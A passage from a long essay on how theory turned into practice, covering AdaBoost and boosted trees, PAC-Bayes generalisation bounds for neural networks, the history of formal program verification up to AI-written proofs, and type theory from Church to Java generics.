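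Schapire's method works only because Valiant's definition requires a learner to cope with every source of examples, including the artificial ones in the last two steps. Kearns and Valiant's discouraging result held for one fixed source, where the method isn't available. The requirement is therefore useful, even though it looks excessive for a bank, which has only one population of applicants.

Schapire thought the construction might have practical uses, but it produced nested votes and required knowing in advance how much better than chance the learner was. Freund and Schapire removed both obstacles with a method called AdaBoost in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995).

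### AdaBoost with ten emails

AdaBoost gives every training example a weight and raises the weights of the examples the latest rule got wrong. A rule's error r is the total weight of its mistakes. In the final vote, the rule's vote is multiplied by α = ½ ln((1 − r)/r), so more accurate rules count for more. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each mistake by e^α and of each correct answer by e^(−α), then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

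Suppose there are ten emails, each with a weight of 0.1, and the first rule for spotting spam is wrong about emails 1, 2 and 3. Then r is 0.3 and α is 0.42. The weights of the three mistakes grow to 0.153 and the others shrink to 0.065. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 makes them 0.167 and 0.071, so the three mistakes together have exactly half the total weight. Suppose the second rule is wrong about emails 4 to 6 and the third about emails 7 to 9.

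| Emails | Weight at the start | After the first rule | After the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.106 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.167 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.045 |

The second rule's error is 3 × 0.071, or 0.21, which gives it a vote of 0.65. The third has an error of 0.14 and a vote of 0.92. Any two of the three votes outweigh the other, and no two rules misclassify the same email, so the combination gets all ten right although each rule alone gets three wrong.

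Freund and Schapire proved that errors on the training examples fall exponentially if every rule is somewhat better than chance. If each rule has an error of 40 percent, the bound on training error shrinks by about 2 percent a round, so after 339 rounds no mistakes can remain on a thousand examples. In practice, the method has trouble with wrongly labelled examples because it keeps raising their weights. The original PAC model assumed that all labels were correct.

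### From faces to tables

In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Paul Viola and Michael Jones (2001) used AdaBoost to find faces in photographs. They started with more than 180,000 simple tests for a 24-by-24-pixel window, each comparing the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and AdaBoost chose the useful ones. The first test it picked checks whether the eyes are darker than the cheeks, and the second checks whether they are darker than the bridge of the nose. The individual tests were weak rules, because those chosen early were wrong 10 to 30 percent of the time and those chosen late 40 to 50 percent.

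The detector was fast because it discarded most windows early. With a suitable threshold, the first two tests together kept every face in a validation set and rejected 60 percent of the other windows, using about 60 processor instructions. Windows that passed went on to harder stages. There were 38 stages in all, with over 6,000 tests, but the average window needed only ten tests. On an ordinary 700-megahertz computer, the detector processed 15 frames a second, about 15 times as fast as a version of the best-known neural network detector.

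The most widely used form of boosting came from statisticians' study of why AdaBoost worked. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) explains that AdaBoost adds one rule at a time to reduce a particular measure of total error as steeply as possible. Jerome Friedman and others realised that the same procedure, now called gradient boosting, works for other measures of error. To predict house prices, for example, the simplest version starts with the average price, fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats the last two steps.

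Tianqi Chen released XGBoost, a fast implementation of boosted trees with extra protection against overfitting, in 2014. Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, published descriptions of 29 winning entries on its blog in 2015, and 17 of those entries used XGBoost. Microsoft and the Russian company Yandex later released their own implementations, LightGBM and CatBoost.

The boosting result dates from 1989. The first system dates from about 2002, when the free image library OpenCV included a detector of Viola and Jones's type. Wide use dates from 2015, when boosted trees were a default for data in tables. The research lag and the adoption lag are both 13 years. A funder of Valiant's 1984 definition would have waited 18 years for the first system. Boosting is labelled "originated", though statisticians might have found something similar without the theory. By 1996 Leo Breiman was combining decision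 trees by voting, for reasons unrelated to PAC learning.

### Boosted trees against neural networks

Boosted trees stayed ahead on tabular data long after neural networks had taken over images and language, but their lead has since shrunk. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 small and medium-sized datasets. Boosted trees were still strong contenders, but ordinary neural networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning, and foundation models did best on the smaller datasets. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. It then reads a new table, with its known answers, and predicts the missing answers without further training.

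By September 2026 these models clearly led the TabArena rankings. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that came first among those used without adjustment. No boosted-tree method on its own made the top twelve for predicting either categories or numbers.

The results for larger tables conflict. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a paper from the company Prior Labs, reports that on tables with up to a million rows, the company's model beats boosted trees that were tuned for eight hours. In *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 datasets, the same model fell far behind on the 22 with more than 100,000 rows. Several of that paper's authors work for Prior Labs, so they had no obvious reason to understate the model's performance. Below 100,000 rows, foundation models were competitive or better. But they also lost to tuned trees and ordinary neural networks on grouped data,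 where a model has to make predictions for, say, a hospital that was not in its training data. PAC guarantees don't cover that situation, because they assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

Practitioners switch methods more slowly than the rankings change. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) describes tree methods as still strong and widely adopted in areas such as healthcare and finance. Boosted trees have been the default for roughly a decade, and they remain a sensible choice for large tables.

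### The first warning

Boosting also gave an early sign that the theory could not explain why the methods it produced worked so well. Freund and Schapire had bounded the error on new examples by the error on the training examples plus a term of roughly √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds, d the VC dimension of the weak rules and m the number of examples. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, this term reaches 1 after a thousand rounds. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is then what theorists call vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing.

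The bound suggested that long runs would make the program overfit, fitting accidents of its training examples and doing worse on new ones. This sometimes happened, but often the program did not overfit even after thousands of rounds, and in some experiments the error on new examples kept falling after the training error had reached zero (Freund and Schapire, 1999, *A Short Introduction to Boosting*).

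Schapire and several colleagues offered an explanation based on margins, which measure how decisively the vote favours the correct answer. Further rounds can make correct votes more decisive, and the group's new bound did not depend on the number of rounds. This is a case of "explained afterwards", but the explanation is only partial. Breiman found a classifier that had better margins than another by every measure but made more errors on new data, and programs designed to maximise the smallest margin did worse than AdaBoost.

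### Random labels

Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, became far more important than boosting, with little help from this theory. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues showed how badly the standard bounds failed to explain it. They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million adjustable parameters still learned all 50,000 labels. On new photographs it was right about 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training data perfectly, but it was right on 86 percent of new photographs, even without the usual measures against overfitting.

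Zhang and colleagues also randomised the labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million pictures in a thousand categories, and a larger network learned 95 percent of the random labels.

Any bound that depends only on the set of possible rules, the number of examples and the training error must give the same figure for the true labels and the random ones, because all three are the same in both cases. That figure has to allow for the 90 percent error that occurred with random labels, so the bound can't explain why the error with true labels was only 14 percent.

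The finite bound also fails by a wide margin. If each of the 1.65 million parameters takes 32 bits, the network can represent 2^(53 million) rules. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound requires 730 million examples, nearly 15,000 times as many as the network was trained on.

### Bounds that depend on the answer

A better bound has to treat a simple rule differently from a complicated one, even if the network could represent both, as David McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorems of 1999 do. In the simplest case, the learner gives each rule h a prior share P(h) before seeing any data, and the shares add up to at most 1. If we split the allowed failure probability δ among the rules in the same proportions and otherwise repeat the argument for finite H, we find that a rule with no training errors has a true error of at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

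Shorter descriptions can have larger shares. If a trained network compresses to 10,000 bits, its share can be 2^(−10,000), and with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the bound is 14 percent. If the labels are instead chosen at random from ten categories, recording all 50,000 takes about 166,000 bits. A network that has memorised them usually can't be compressed below that, so the bound exceeds 200 percent.

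Real networks are harder to compress than this example suggests. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a meaningful bound for a small network that recognised handwritten digits, guaranteeing an error of at most about 16 percent when the actual error was about 3 percent. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models, including a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 compressed to two bits per parameter. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that guarantees for compressed models need not hold for the originals.

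Newer work often covers only a small adjustment to an existing model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies the choice of a prompt, the text that instructs a language model. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so by the finite bound, only about 4,700 examples are enough if some prompt works perfectly. PAC-Bayes can reduce that number by favouring plausible prompts. Other papers apply similar bounds to language models that judge answers (*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, 2026) and to training with automatically checked rewards (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

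These bounds explain why a network that fits its data and compresses well should also do well on similar new data, but not why training finds compressible networks when it could find ones that merely memorise. They also do not cover data from a different source, which is a serious gap for the researchers who now pursue learning theory for AI alignment.

### Was the theory irrelevant?

Engineers have mostly built deep networks without PAC theory. They choose a network's size by experiment and test it on examples they have kept aside. PAC theory does justify this test. When a single rule is fixed in advance, the ln|H| term is zero, and if the rule makes no mistakes on 60 fresh examples, its error is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But statisticians knew this long before PAC learning was introduced in 1984. Some theory even wrongly suggested that training large networks would be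 impractical. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of just three neurons is NP-complete in the worst case, but engineers went on to train networks with billions of parameters.

Defenders of the theory reply that it supplied the concepts for stating the puzzle, and they are partly right. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is striking because theorists had already linked the ability to fit random labels to poor performance on new data, and had derived bounds precise enough for an experiment to show that they failed. In 1998 Peter Bartlett had also shown that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number, which was a step towards an answer. But most of these concepts come from Vapnik's statistical tradition. Valiant's own addition, the requirement that learning take polynomial time, has little to do with the puzzle.

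The case for Valiant's definition therefore rests mainly on boosting. Kearns and Valiant's question makes sense only with a precise definition of what a learner must achieve, and Schapire's answer used the part of that definition that looks least realistic. For deep networks the label is "explained afterwards", and the explanation is still incomplete. A funder who backed this work in 1984 hoping for a theory of neural networks would have been disappointed, but the work led to boosted trees, the best method for spreadsheet data.

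## Formal verification: half a century from Hoare logic to routine use

Formal verification aims for a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification on every input. This is stronger than a PAC guarantee, which allows a learned rule to be slightly wrong and leaves a small chance that it is much worse. In 1967 Robert Floyd showed how to attach a statement to each point in a program's flowchart and prove that the statement is true whenever the program reaches that point. In 1969 Tony Hoare, at Queen's University Belfast, turned Floyd's method into rules for ordinary program text.

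The basic unit of Hoare logic is the triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For example, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a correct triple, where := means "becomes". Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition, x = 5, by replacing x with its new value, x + 1. The result, x + 1 = 5, must be true beforehand, so x must be 4.

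### Proving a loop correct

Loops are harder because the number of passes depends on the input. One of Hoare's own examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x, the quotient q starts at 0, and the loop has three lines:

```
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

If x is 17 and y is 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q counts up to 3, which gives the correct quotient, 3, and remainder, 2. But there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, too many to test. A proof can cover all whole numbers x ≥ 0 and y > 0 by using an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is x = qy + r and r ≥ 0.

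1. At the start, q is 0 and r is x, so the invariant states that x = 0 × y + x and x ≥ 0, which is true.
2. Suppose the invariant is true and the loop makes another pass. The new quotient is q + 1 and the new remainder is r − y. Since (q + 1)y + (r − y) = qy + r, the total is still x. The new remainder isn't negative, because the loop makes a pass only if r ≥ y.
3. When the loop stops, r < y. Together with the invariant, this means that x = qy + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is the definition of division with remainder.

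A complete proof must also show that the loop stops. When y is positive, it does, because each pass lowers r by at least 1 and r can't fall below 0. Floyd's paper covered this step, but Hoare's rules left it out. If y is 0, the loop runs forever, and the triple is still correct because it covers only programs that finish.

A proof that a program is correct applies to an idealised machine unless someone specifies the limits of the real one. In 1983 Jon Bentley used this kind of proof to derive a program for binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range to search. In 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that the program failed on lists of more than about a billion entries, because the sum of two positions became too large for the variable that stored it. Bloch had put the same error into Java's standard library, where it lasted about nine years.

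### The 1979 dispute

By the late 1970s, researchers had proved many small algorithms correct but no large program in everyday use. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that this would not change. They wrote that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, simplified it and used the theorem elsewhere without trouble, not because someone has written out every logical step. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a mistake in it.

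They thought nobody would do this for a program. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof, so shallow and dull that no one will ever read it. They also doubted that such a verifier was possible, and wrote, "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

They also objected that the specification of a complicated system can be nearly as long as the program, and may change daily. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. A specification also starts as informal wishes, and no proof can show that the formal version matches them. Finally, they feared that engineers who believed a system had been proved correct would remove its safeguards. This happened 26 years later with HMQV, the key-agreement protocol that lost a necessary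 check because of a faulty proof.

Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a services company, thanked the three in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) for explaining why he need not look for proofs of his firm's programs. Leslie Lamport also responded to the three in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He thought they had made excellent observations but offered a false choice between engineering that ignores verification and a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in, though he admitted that there were quite a few such supporters.

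For the next two decades the sceptics looked right. The British Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical software, but Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, found little evidence of what they achieved. The National Research Council judged in 1999 that full verification was still "too onerous to contemplate for routine programming", and that tools could handle only problems that could be described in a few dozen pages.

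In 1996 Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof, since he and his colleagues had expected large unproved programs to fail far more often than they did. He credited careful design reviews, heavy testing, fixing errors as users reported them, and extra checks that limited the damage from the errors that remained. He also argued that theory had helped indirectly, through better programming languages and habits. For example, Floyd had meant assertions as steps in a proof, but programmers put them into code to signal an error during testing if a statement is false. Hoare later reported that Microsoft's Office programs contained about a quarter of a million assertions. The theory's role in this use is "guided", and few of the programmers involved ever proved anything.

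### Checking every state

A less ambitious method succeeded first. Hoare's triples suit programs that take an input, compute and stop, but an operating system or a telephone exchange is meant to keep running. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed describing such systems with temporal logic, which philosophers had developed in the 1950s to reason about tense. It adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so an engineer can write "always, if someone requests the printer, they eventually get it".

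In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and in 1982 Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, found that a computer could check such statements without a human-written proof if the system has finitely many states. Their method, model checking, explores every state the system can reach. Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer. Each checks that the printer is free, marks it as taken, prints, and then marks it as free again. The rule is that they must never both be printing.

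The checker starts with both programs idle and lists every state that one step can lead to, then every new state one step from those, and so on. After eight harmless states it reaches one in which both are printing, and it can report the steps that led there: A checks, B checks, A starts, B starts. An engineer can fix the design by making "check and mark as taken" a single step that nothing can interrupt. The checker then finds only three reachable states, and the programs never print at the same time in any of them. Because no step leads out of those three, the rule holds however long the programs run.

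Engineers liked that a failed check came with an example of the failure. The difficulty was the number of states, which doubles with every extra on-off switch. Even a small circuit with 300 switches can have 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Randal Bryant found a partial way round this in 1986 with binary decision diagrams. A diagram represents a set of states by asking a yes-or-no question about each switch in turn, and merges any branches that continue identically. The 300 switches have 2²⁹⁹ states in which an even number are on, but the diagram only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even, so it needs 599 questions. In 1987 Ken McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could work on such diagrams directly instead of listing states. By 1990 he and his colleagues had checked designs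 with more than 10²⁰ states. Later tools also used satisfiability solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true.

### The Pentium bug

In June 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was adding up reciprocals of prime numbers when he noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium chip gave slightly wrong results. The chip divided by looking up successive digits of the answer in a table, and some of the entries were missing. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see an error once in 27,000 years, but this did not reassure customers. The company offered to replace every chip, and set aside $475 million to do so.

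The episode gave chip makers a reason to pay for formal verification. Plain model checking could not have verified the whole divider, because Bryant had proved that his diagrams grow exponentially for multiplication, and division is no easier. In 1996 he showed that the diagrams could check one step of a divider like the Pentium's, including the table. AMD, Intel's main competitor, hired J Strother Moore and colleagues to prove with a theorem prover that its next chip's division routine was correct. Intel combined several methods. For the Pentium 4, which went on sale in 2000, its engineers proved more than 10,000 statements and found over 100 errors, about 20 of which testing would probably have missed. For part of the Core i7, released in 2008, they spent about twenty person-years on verification and stopped using conventional random testing for that part.

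Formal verification suited chips better than software. A chip has a fixed number of switches, and its maker can't send out a correction after selling it. Division on a chip was also easy to specify, because mathematicians settled what division means long ago and an industry standard defines how to round the result.

The result date for model checking is 1981. IBM's chip designers were using a model checker called RuleBase by 1996, and in 2005 two industry standards gave designers ways to write temporal statements about circuits. The research lag is therefore 15 years (1981 to 1996) and the adoption lag is nine (1996 to 2005). The label is "originated", with the reservation that Colin West of IBM had already used a program to explore the states of a proposed communications standard in the late 1970s. The National Research Council credits his work with starting the use of mathematics in protocol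 design.

### Trains, a compiler and a kernel

Trains were the first public application of proofs about software. In 1989, Paris introduced SACEM, a control system that let trains run closer together on a busy suburban line. Its engineers proved parts of the program correct using Hoare-style assertions. Engineers went further on the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998 with about 86,000 lines of code derived from a proved design.

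Compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, were a more general target, because a compiler error can make a correct program run incorrectly. From 2005, Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. They used Rocq (then called Coq), a proof assistant that checks each step of a human-written proof. The work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

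Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues at the University of Utah, who had no part in building CompCert, then tested it alongside other compilers. They wrote a program that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading free compilers. They found some in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover or in its description of the processor. After Leroy's group fixed those, the Utah group found no further case of wrong code in six years of computer time. They found errors in every other compiler's stages for simplifying and speeding up a program, but found none in CompCert's proved versions of those stages.

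This is better evidence than the comparison of RSA paddings, because the same outsiders ran the same test on all the compilers. Even so, most programmers use GCC and LLVM, which produce faster code and support more languages and processors. CompCert's customers have mainly been in industries such as nuclear power, where companies have to convince a regulator.

The proof of seL4, completed in Australia in 2009, is the usual benchmark for how much work verification used to take. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else, and has 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code does exactly what its specification describes. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent on reusable tools and methods. Each line of C took roughly half a day of work and 23 lines of proof. Testing had revealed 16 bugs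 in the code before the proof work revealed another 144.

### Infer and Amazon

Few companies can spend half a day verifying each line of code, so the software industry mostly adopted methods with weaker guarantees. One came from a weakness in Hoare's logic. If a program stores 0 in the memory cell at address a, whether the cell at address b changes depends on whether a and b are the same address. With a hundred addresses, a proof has to keep track of 4,950 pairs.

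Around 2001 Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed separation logic, which adds the symbol ∗ to Hoare's notation. P ∗ Q means that P and Q are true of non-overlapping parts of memory. If a command works correctly on the part that P describes, it does not change the other part, so Q remains true without further proof. A tool can therefore analyse one procedure at a time and reanalyse only what has changed.

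O'Hearn, Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano and others built this into Infer, a program that looks for memory errors without anyone writing a specification. Facebook bought their company in 2013. At first Infer ran overnight and sent engineers lists of possible bugs, almost none of which they fixed. Without changing the analysis, the team then made Infer comment on each change while the engineer was still working on it, and the share of reports that engineers acted on rose above 70 percent. Infer covers only certain kinds of error and can miss some of those, so it does not prove a program correct, but by 2019 Facebook's engineers had used it to fix more than 100,000 problems.

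Amazon Web Services started by checking designs instead of code. Chris Newcombe and colleagues described in 2015 how its engineers modeled ten large systems in TLA+, a language Lamport had based on temporal logic, and ran a model checker on the models. In the design of the DynamoDB database, the checker found a bug that could lose data after a specific sequence of 35 steps. Extensive review and testing had missed it. New users needed two or three weeks to learn the language. The group described the method as debugging designs and avoided the word "formal" so as not to put colleagues off.

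In a 2025 account, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai described a wider mix of methods at Amazon. Many teams had moved to P, a language closer to ordinary programming, and Amazon used it when changing how its main storage service keeps copies of data consistent. Teams also simulated failures, tested with random inputs, and compared the logs of running systems with the models. Full proofs of code remained limited to small, critical components such as encryption and access control, where they sometimes made faster code possible. After proving an RSA signing routine correct, Amazon could use a more aggressive design that was 33 to 94 percent faster, depending on the key size.

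| | Result | First system | Wide use | Research lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs of programs | 1967 | 1989 | 2017 | 22 years | 28 years |
| Model checking | 1981 | 1996 | 2005 | 15 years | 9 years |
| Separation logic | 2001 | 2014 | 2015 | 13 years | 1 year |

Program proofs count as widely used from the year Mozilla added a proved implementation of a common key exchange to Firefox, fifty years after Floyd's paper, though the proved code was still a tiny part of the browser. The dates for separation logic come from Infer at Facebook, which by 2015 ran on every change to the company's main phone apps. Program proofs are classed as having "originated" a practice, while separation logic is classed as having "guided" one because programmers already had tools for finding memory errors.

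### Proofs written by AI

Most of the cost of seL4 was experts' time writing proofs. Language models turned out to suit this work well. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explained that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine carefully, so they don't need to trust the model.

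In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work. Distefano was among the researchers. They started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. Google runs such tests on a large scale for open-source software, but there are 10²⁴ possible inputs of just ten bytes, so testing cannot cover them all. The researchers turned each test into a statement about every input of less than 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote a proof that Rocq could check.

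*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs were 900 times as long as the proof of seL4, yet the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and a 600,000-line proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. People therefore no longer have to write the proofs, though the proofs have not become shorter. Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents, let certain inputs overwrite memory.

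The guarantee is much weaker than the one for seL4. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A library that returns the wrong answer can still pass unless an assertion catches the error. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, while most phones and laptops use other processors. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the proof covers only the patched version. Claude could not prove some targets.

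Three weeks later Google DeepMind published a more demanding result. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the messaging app, down to the machine instructions for the type of processor in most phones. One property is that someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. Proofs about TLS had covered the protocol but not the code that implements it, which is how a bug like Heartbleed got through. The Signal proofs connect the protocol to the code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

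### What still needs a reader

These results refute much of the 1979 argument. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read the proofs, but that no longer matters much because a machine can check them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, about 60,000 lines of Rocq, which settled doubts that human readers had been unable to resolve. The objection that programs change too fast also loses force if a model can redo a proof in days.

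Their point about specifications has held up better. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, gives the example of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that an AI system rewrote and proved correct. The theorem states that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. That guarantee is clear and useful, but two programs that just copied their input would also satisfy it. It also doesn't imply that the program can open files compressed by other software. That would need a separate proof, which someone would have to think to ask for.

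Specifications can also contain mistakes. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes one in a verified library that includes ML-KEM, the lattice encryption standard. The formula for decompressing data, against which the code was supposed to be proved correct, had the wrong rounding constant. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen, the company that wrote the library, but anyone can compare the formula with the standard. Errors can also occur in software that a proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz testing a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends.

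Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they proved and the assumptions they made. When seL4 and CompCert were built, readers could assume that experts had spent years choosing a worthwhile specification and that reviewers had examined it. An AI model can now produce thousands of proofs of trivial statements, and all of them will pass the checker. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells this service, but the errors in zlib and ML-KEM support their claim.

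Making proofs easier to produce will help most where a good specification already exists, as it does for arithmetic, encryption and file formats. For example, *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft is verifying new code in Windows's cryptographic library against the published standards. Easier proving will help less with user interfaces, for which nobody has a formal specification. Programs like the French railway's payroll fall in between. An AI system could probably prove such a program correct today, but someone would first have to write down all 3,000 pay rates and check that they were right.

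## Type theory: from logic to Java, Rust and Lean

Few programmers write specifications for a theorem prover, but most write very small ones, called types. A type states what kind of value an expression can have, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of dates. Suppose a function adds 1 to a number and someone passes it the text "98765432". JavaScript joins the two and returns the text "987654321", while a Java compiler rejects the program. A language's type system is the set of rules its compiler uses to accept or reject programs in this way. The type system is sound if every program it accepts behaves as its types describe.

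### Programs as proofs

The logician Alonzo Church published the typed lambda calculus in 1940 as a foundation for mathematics. The lambda calculus is a notation for functions, in which λx. x + 1 is the function that adds 1 to its input. Church's first version, from the early 1930s, allowed a function to take itself as input, and in 1935 his students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser derived a contradiction from it. In the 1940 version every function has a type such as A → B, meaning it takes an A and returns a B. A function of this type can't take itself as input, because A would have to be the same type as A → B, which is always longer than A.

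The main rule is that if f has type A → B and a has type A, then f(a) has type B. Without the f and the a, this is one of the oldest rules of logic: from "A implies B" and A, conclude B. Haskell Curry noticed the resemblance in 1934, and William Howard worked it out fully in notes that circulated from 1969. In Howard's version a type is a statement, and a program of that type is a proof of it. A pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B is a proof of "A and B". A program that swaps the two halves of a pair therefore proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". In the proof assistant Lean this takes one line:

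```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The program after := takes the second half of h and then the first. To check the proof, Lean only has to check that this program has the type B ∧ A.

Basic types owe little to this theory. Fortran distinguished whole numbers from decimals in 1957 because computers stored them differently. The theory mattered for more sophisticated types, in three lines of work.

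### Generics in Java

In Church's system, a function that reverses lists of numbers can't reverse lists of dates, although the steps are identical. Jean-Yves Girard in 1972 and John Reynolds in 1974 independently invented System F, in which a function can also take a type as input. Reversal then has the type "for every type A, from a list of A to a list of A". Programmers now call such types generics. Girard wanted to prove a theorem about the consistency of arithmetic, while Reynolds was thinking about programming languages.

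Writing out all these types is tedious. In 1978 Robin Milner, at Edinburgh, showed how a compiler could work them out for a restricted form of System F. For example, in the function twice(f, x) = f(f(x)), x has some type a, and f turns an a into some type b. The outer f receives the result of the inner one, so b must be the same as a. The compiler can therefore accept twice for every type a, provided f turns an a into an a. J. B. Wells proved in 1994 that some restriction is necessary, because no algorithm can work out the types for all of System F. Milner's language, ML, began as a tool for building proofs. Miranda, a commercial language with a similar type system, went on sale in 1985.

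Java appeared in 1995 without generics. A list could hold objects of any type, and a programmer who took one out had to state its type, which the compiler could not confirm. In 1997, Martin Odersky and Philip Wadler presented Pizza, an extension of Java that added generics, functions as values, and pattern matching on data, all taken from functional languages. A year later, they and two engineers from Sun, Java's owner, designed GJ, which kept only the generics. Its compiler checked the generic types, then removed them and inserted run-time checks in their place, so new programs could still run alongside old ones. Sun adopted the design in 2004. Java gained functions as values in 2014 and pattern matching on data from about 2021 to 2023.

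The theory's role here is "guided", because engineers had already designed cruder generics for Ada and C++ without much help from System F.

### Twelve years unsound

Nobody noticed a flaw in Java's generics until *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presented a short program that compiles even though it treats a whole number as text. The program uses a class, Constrain<A, B>, whose objects can exist only if every B is also an A, so the compiler treats such an object as evidence that every B is an A. The program declares a variable for an object that would show that, for some type X, every whole number is an X and every X is text. No such object can exist, but Java lets null, the value for "no object", take its place. In Howard's terms, null is a fake proof of every statement. Tony Hoare, who introduced null in 1965, later called it his billion-dollar mistake.

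Researchers had published many formal models of Java. Tate's *Java is Unsound* explains that the soundness proofs were correct but covered only parts of the language, and happened to leave out null. Security proofs for encryption failed in the same way when their models left something out. Amin and Tate conclude that a soundness proof for a small model of one feature gives no guarantee about how that feature interacts with the rest of a language.

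The program does no harm because one of the run-time checks inherited from GJ stops it. Tate calls this good luck. If Sun had dropped compatibility with old programs, it could have left those checks out, and an attacker could have used the flaw to read and overwrite memory.

### Linear types and Rust

Java has a garbage collector, which finds and frees memory the program no longer needs. Programmers in C and C++ free memory themselves, which avoids the collector's delays but is dangerous. If a program frees some memory and later uses it, an attacker may be able to put other data there in between and take control.

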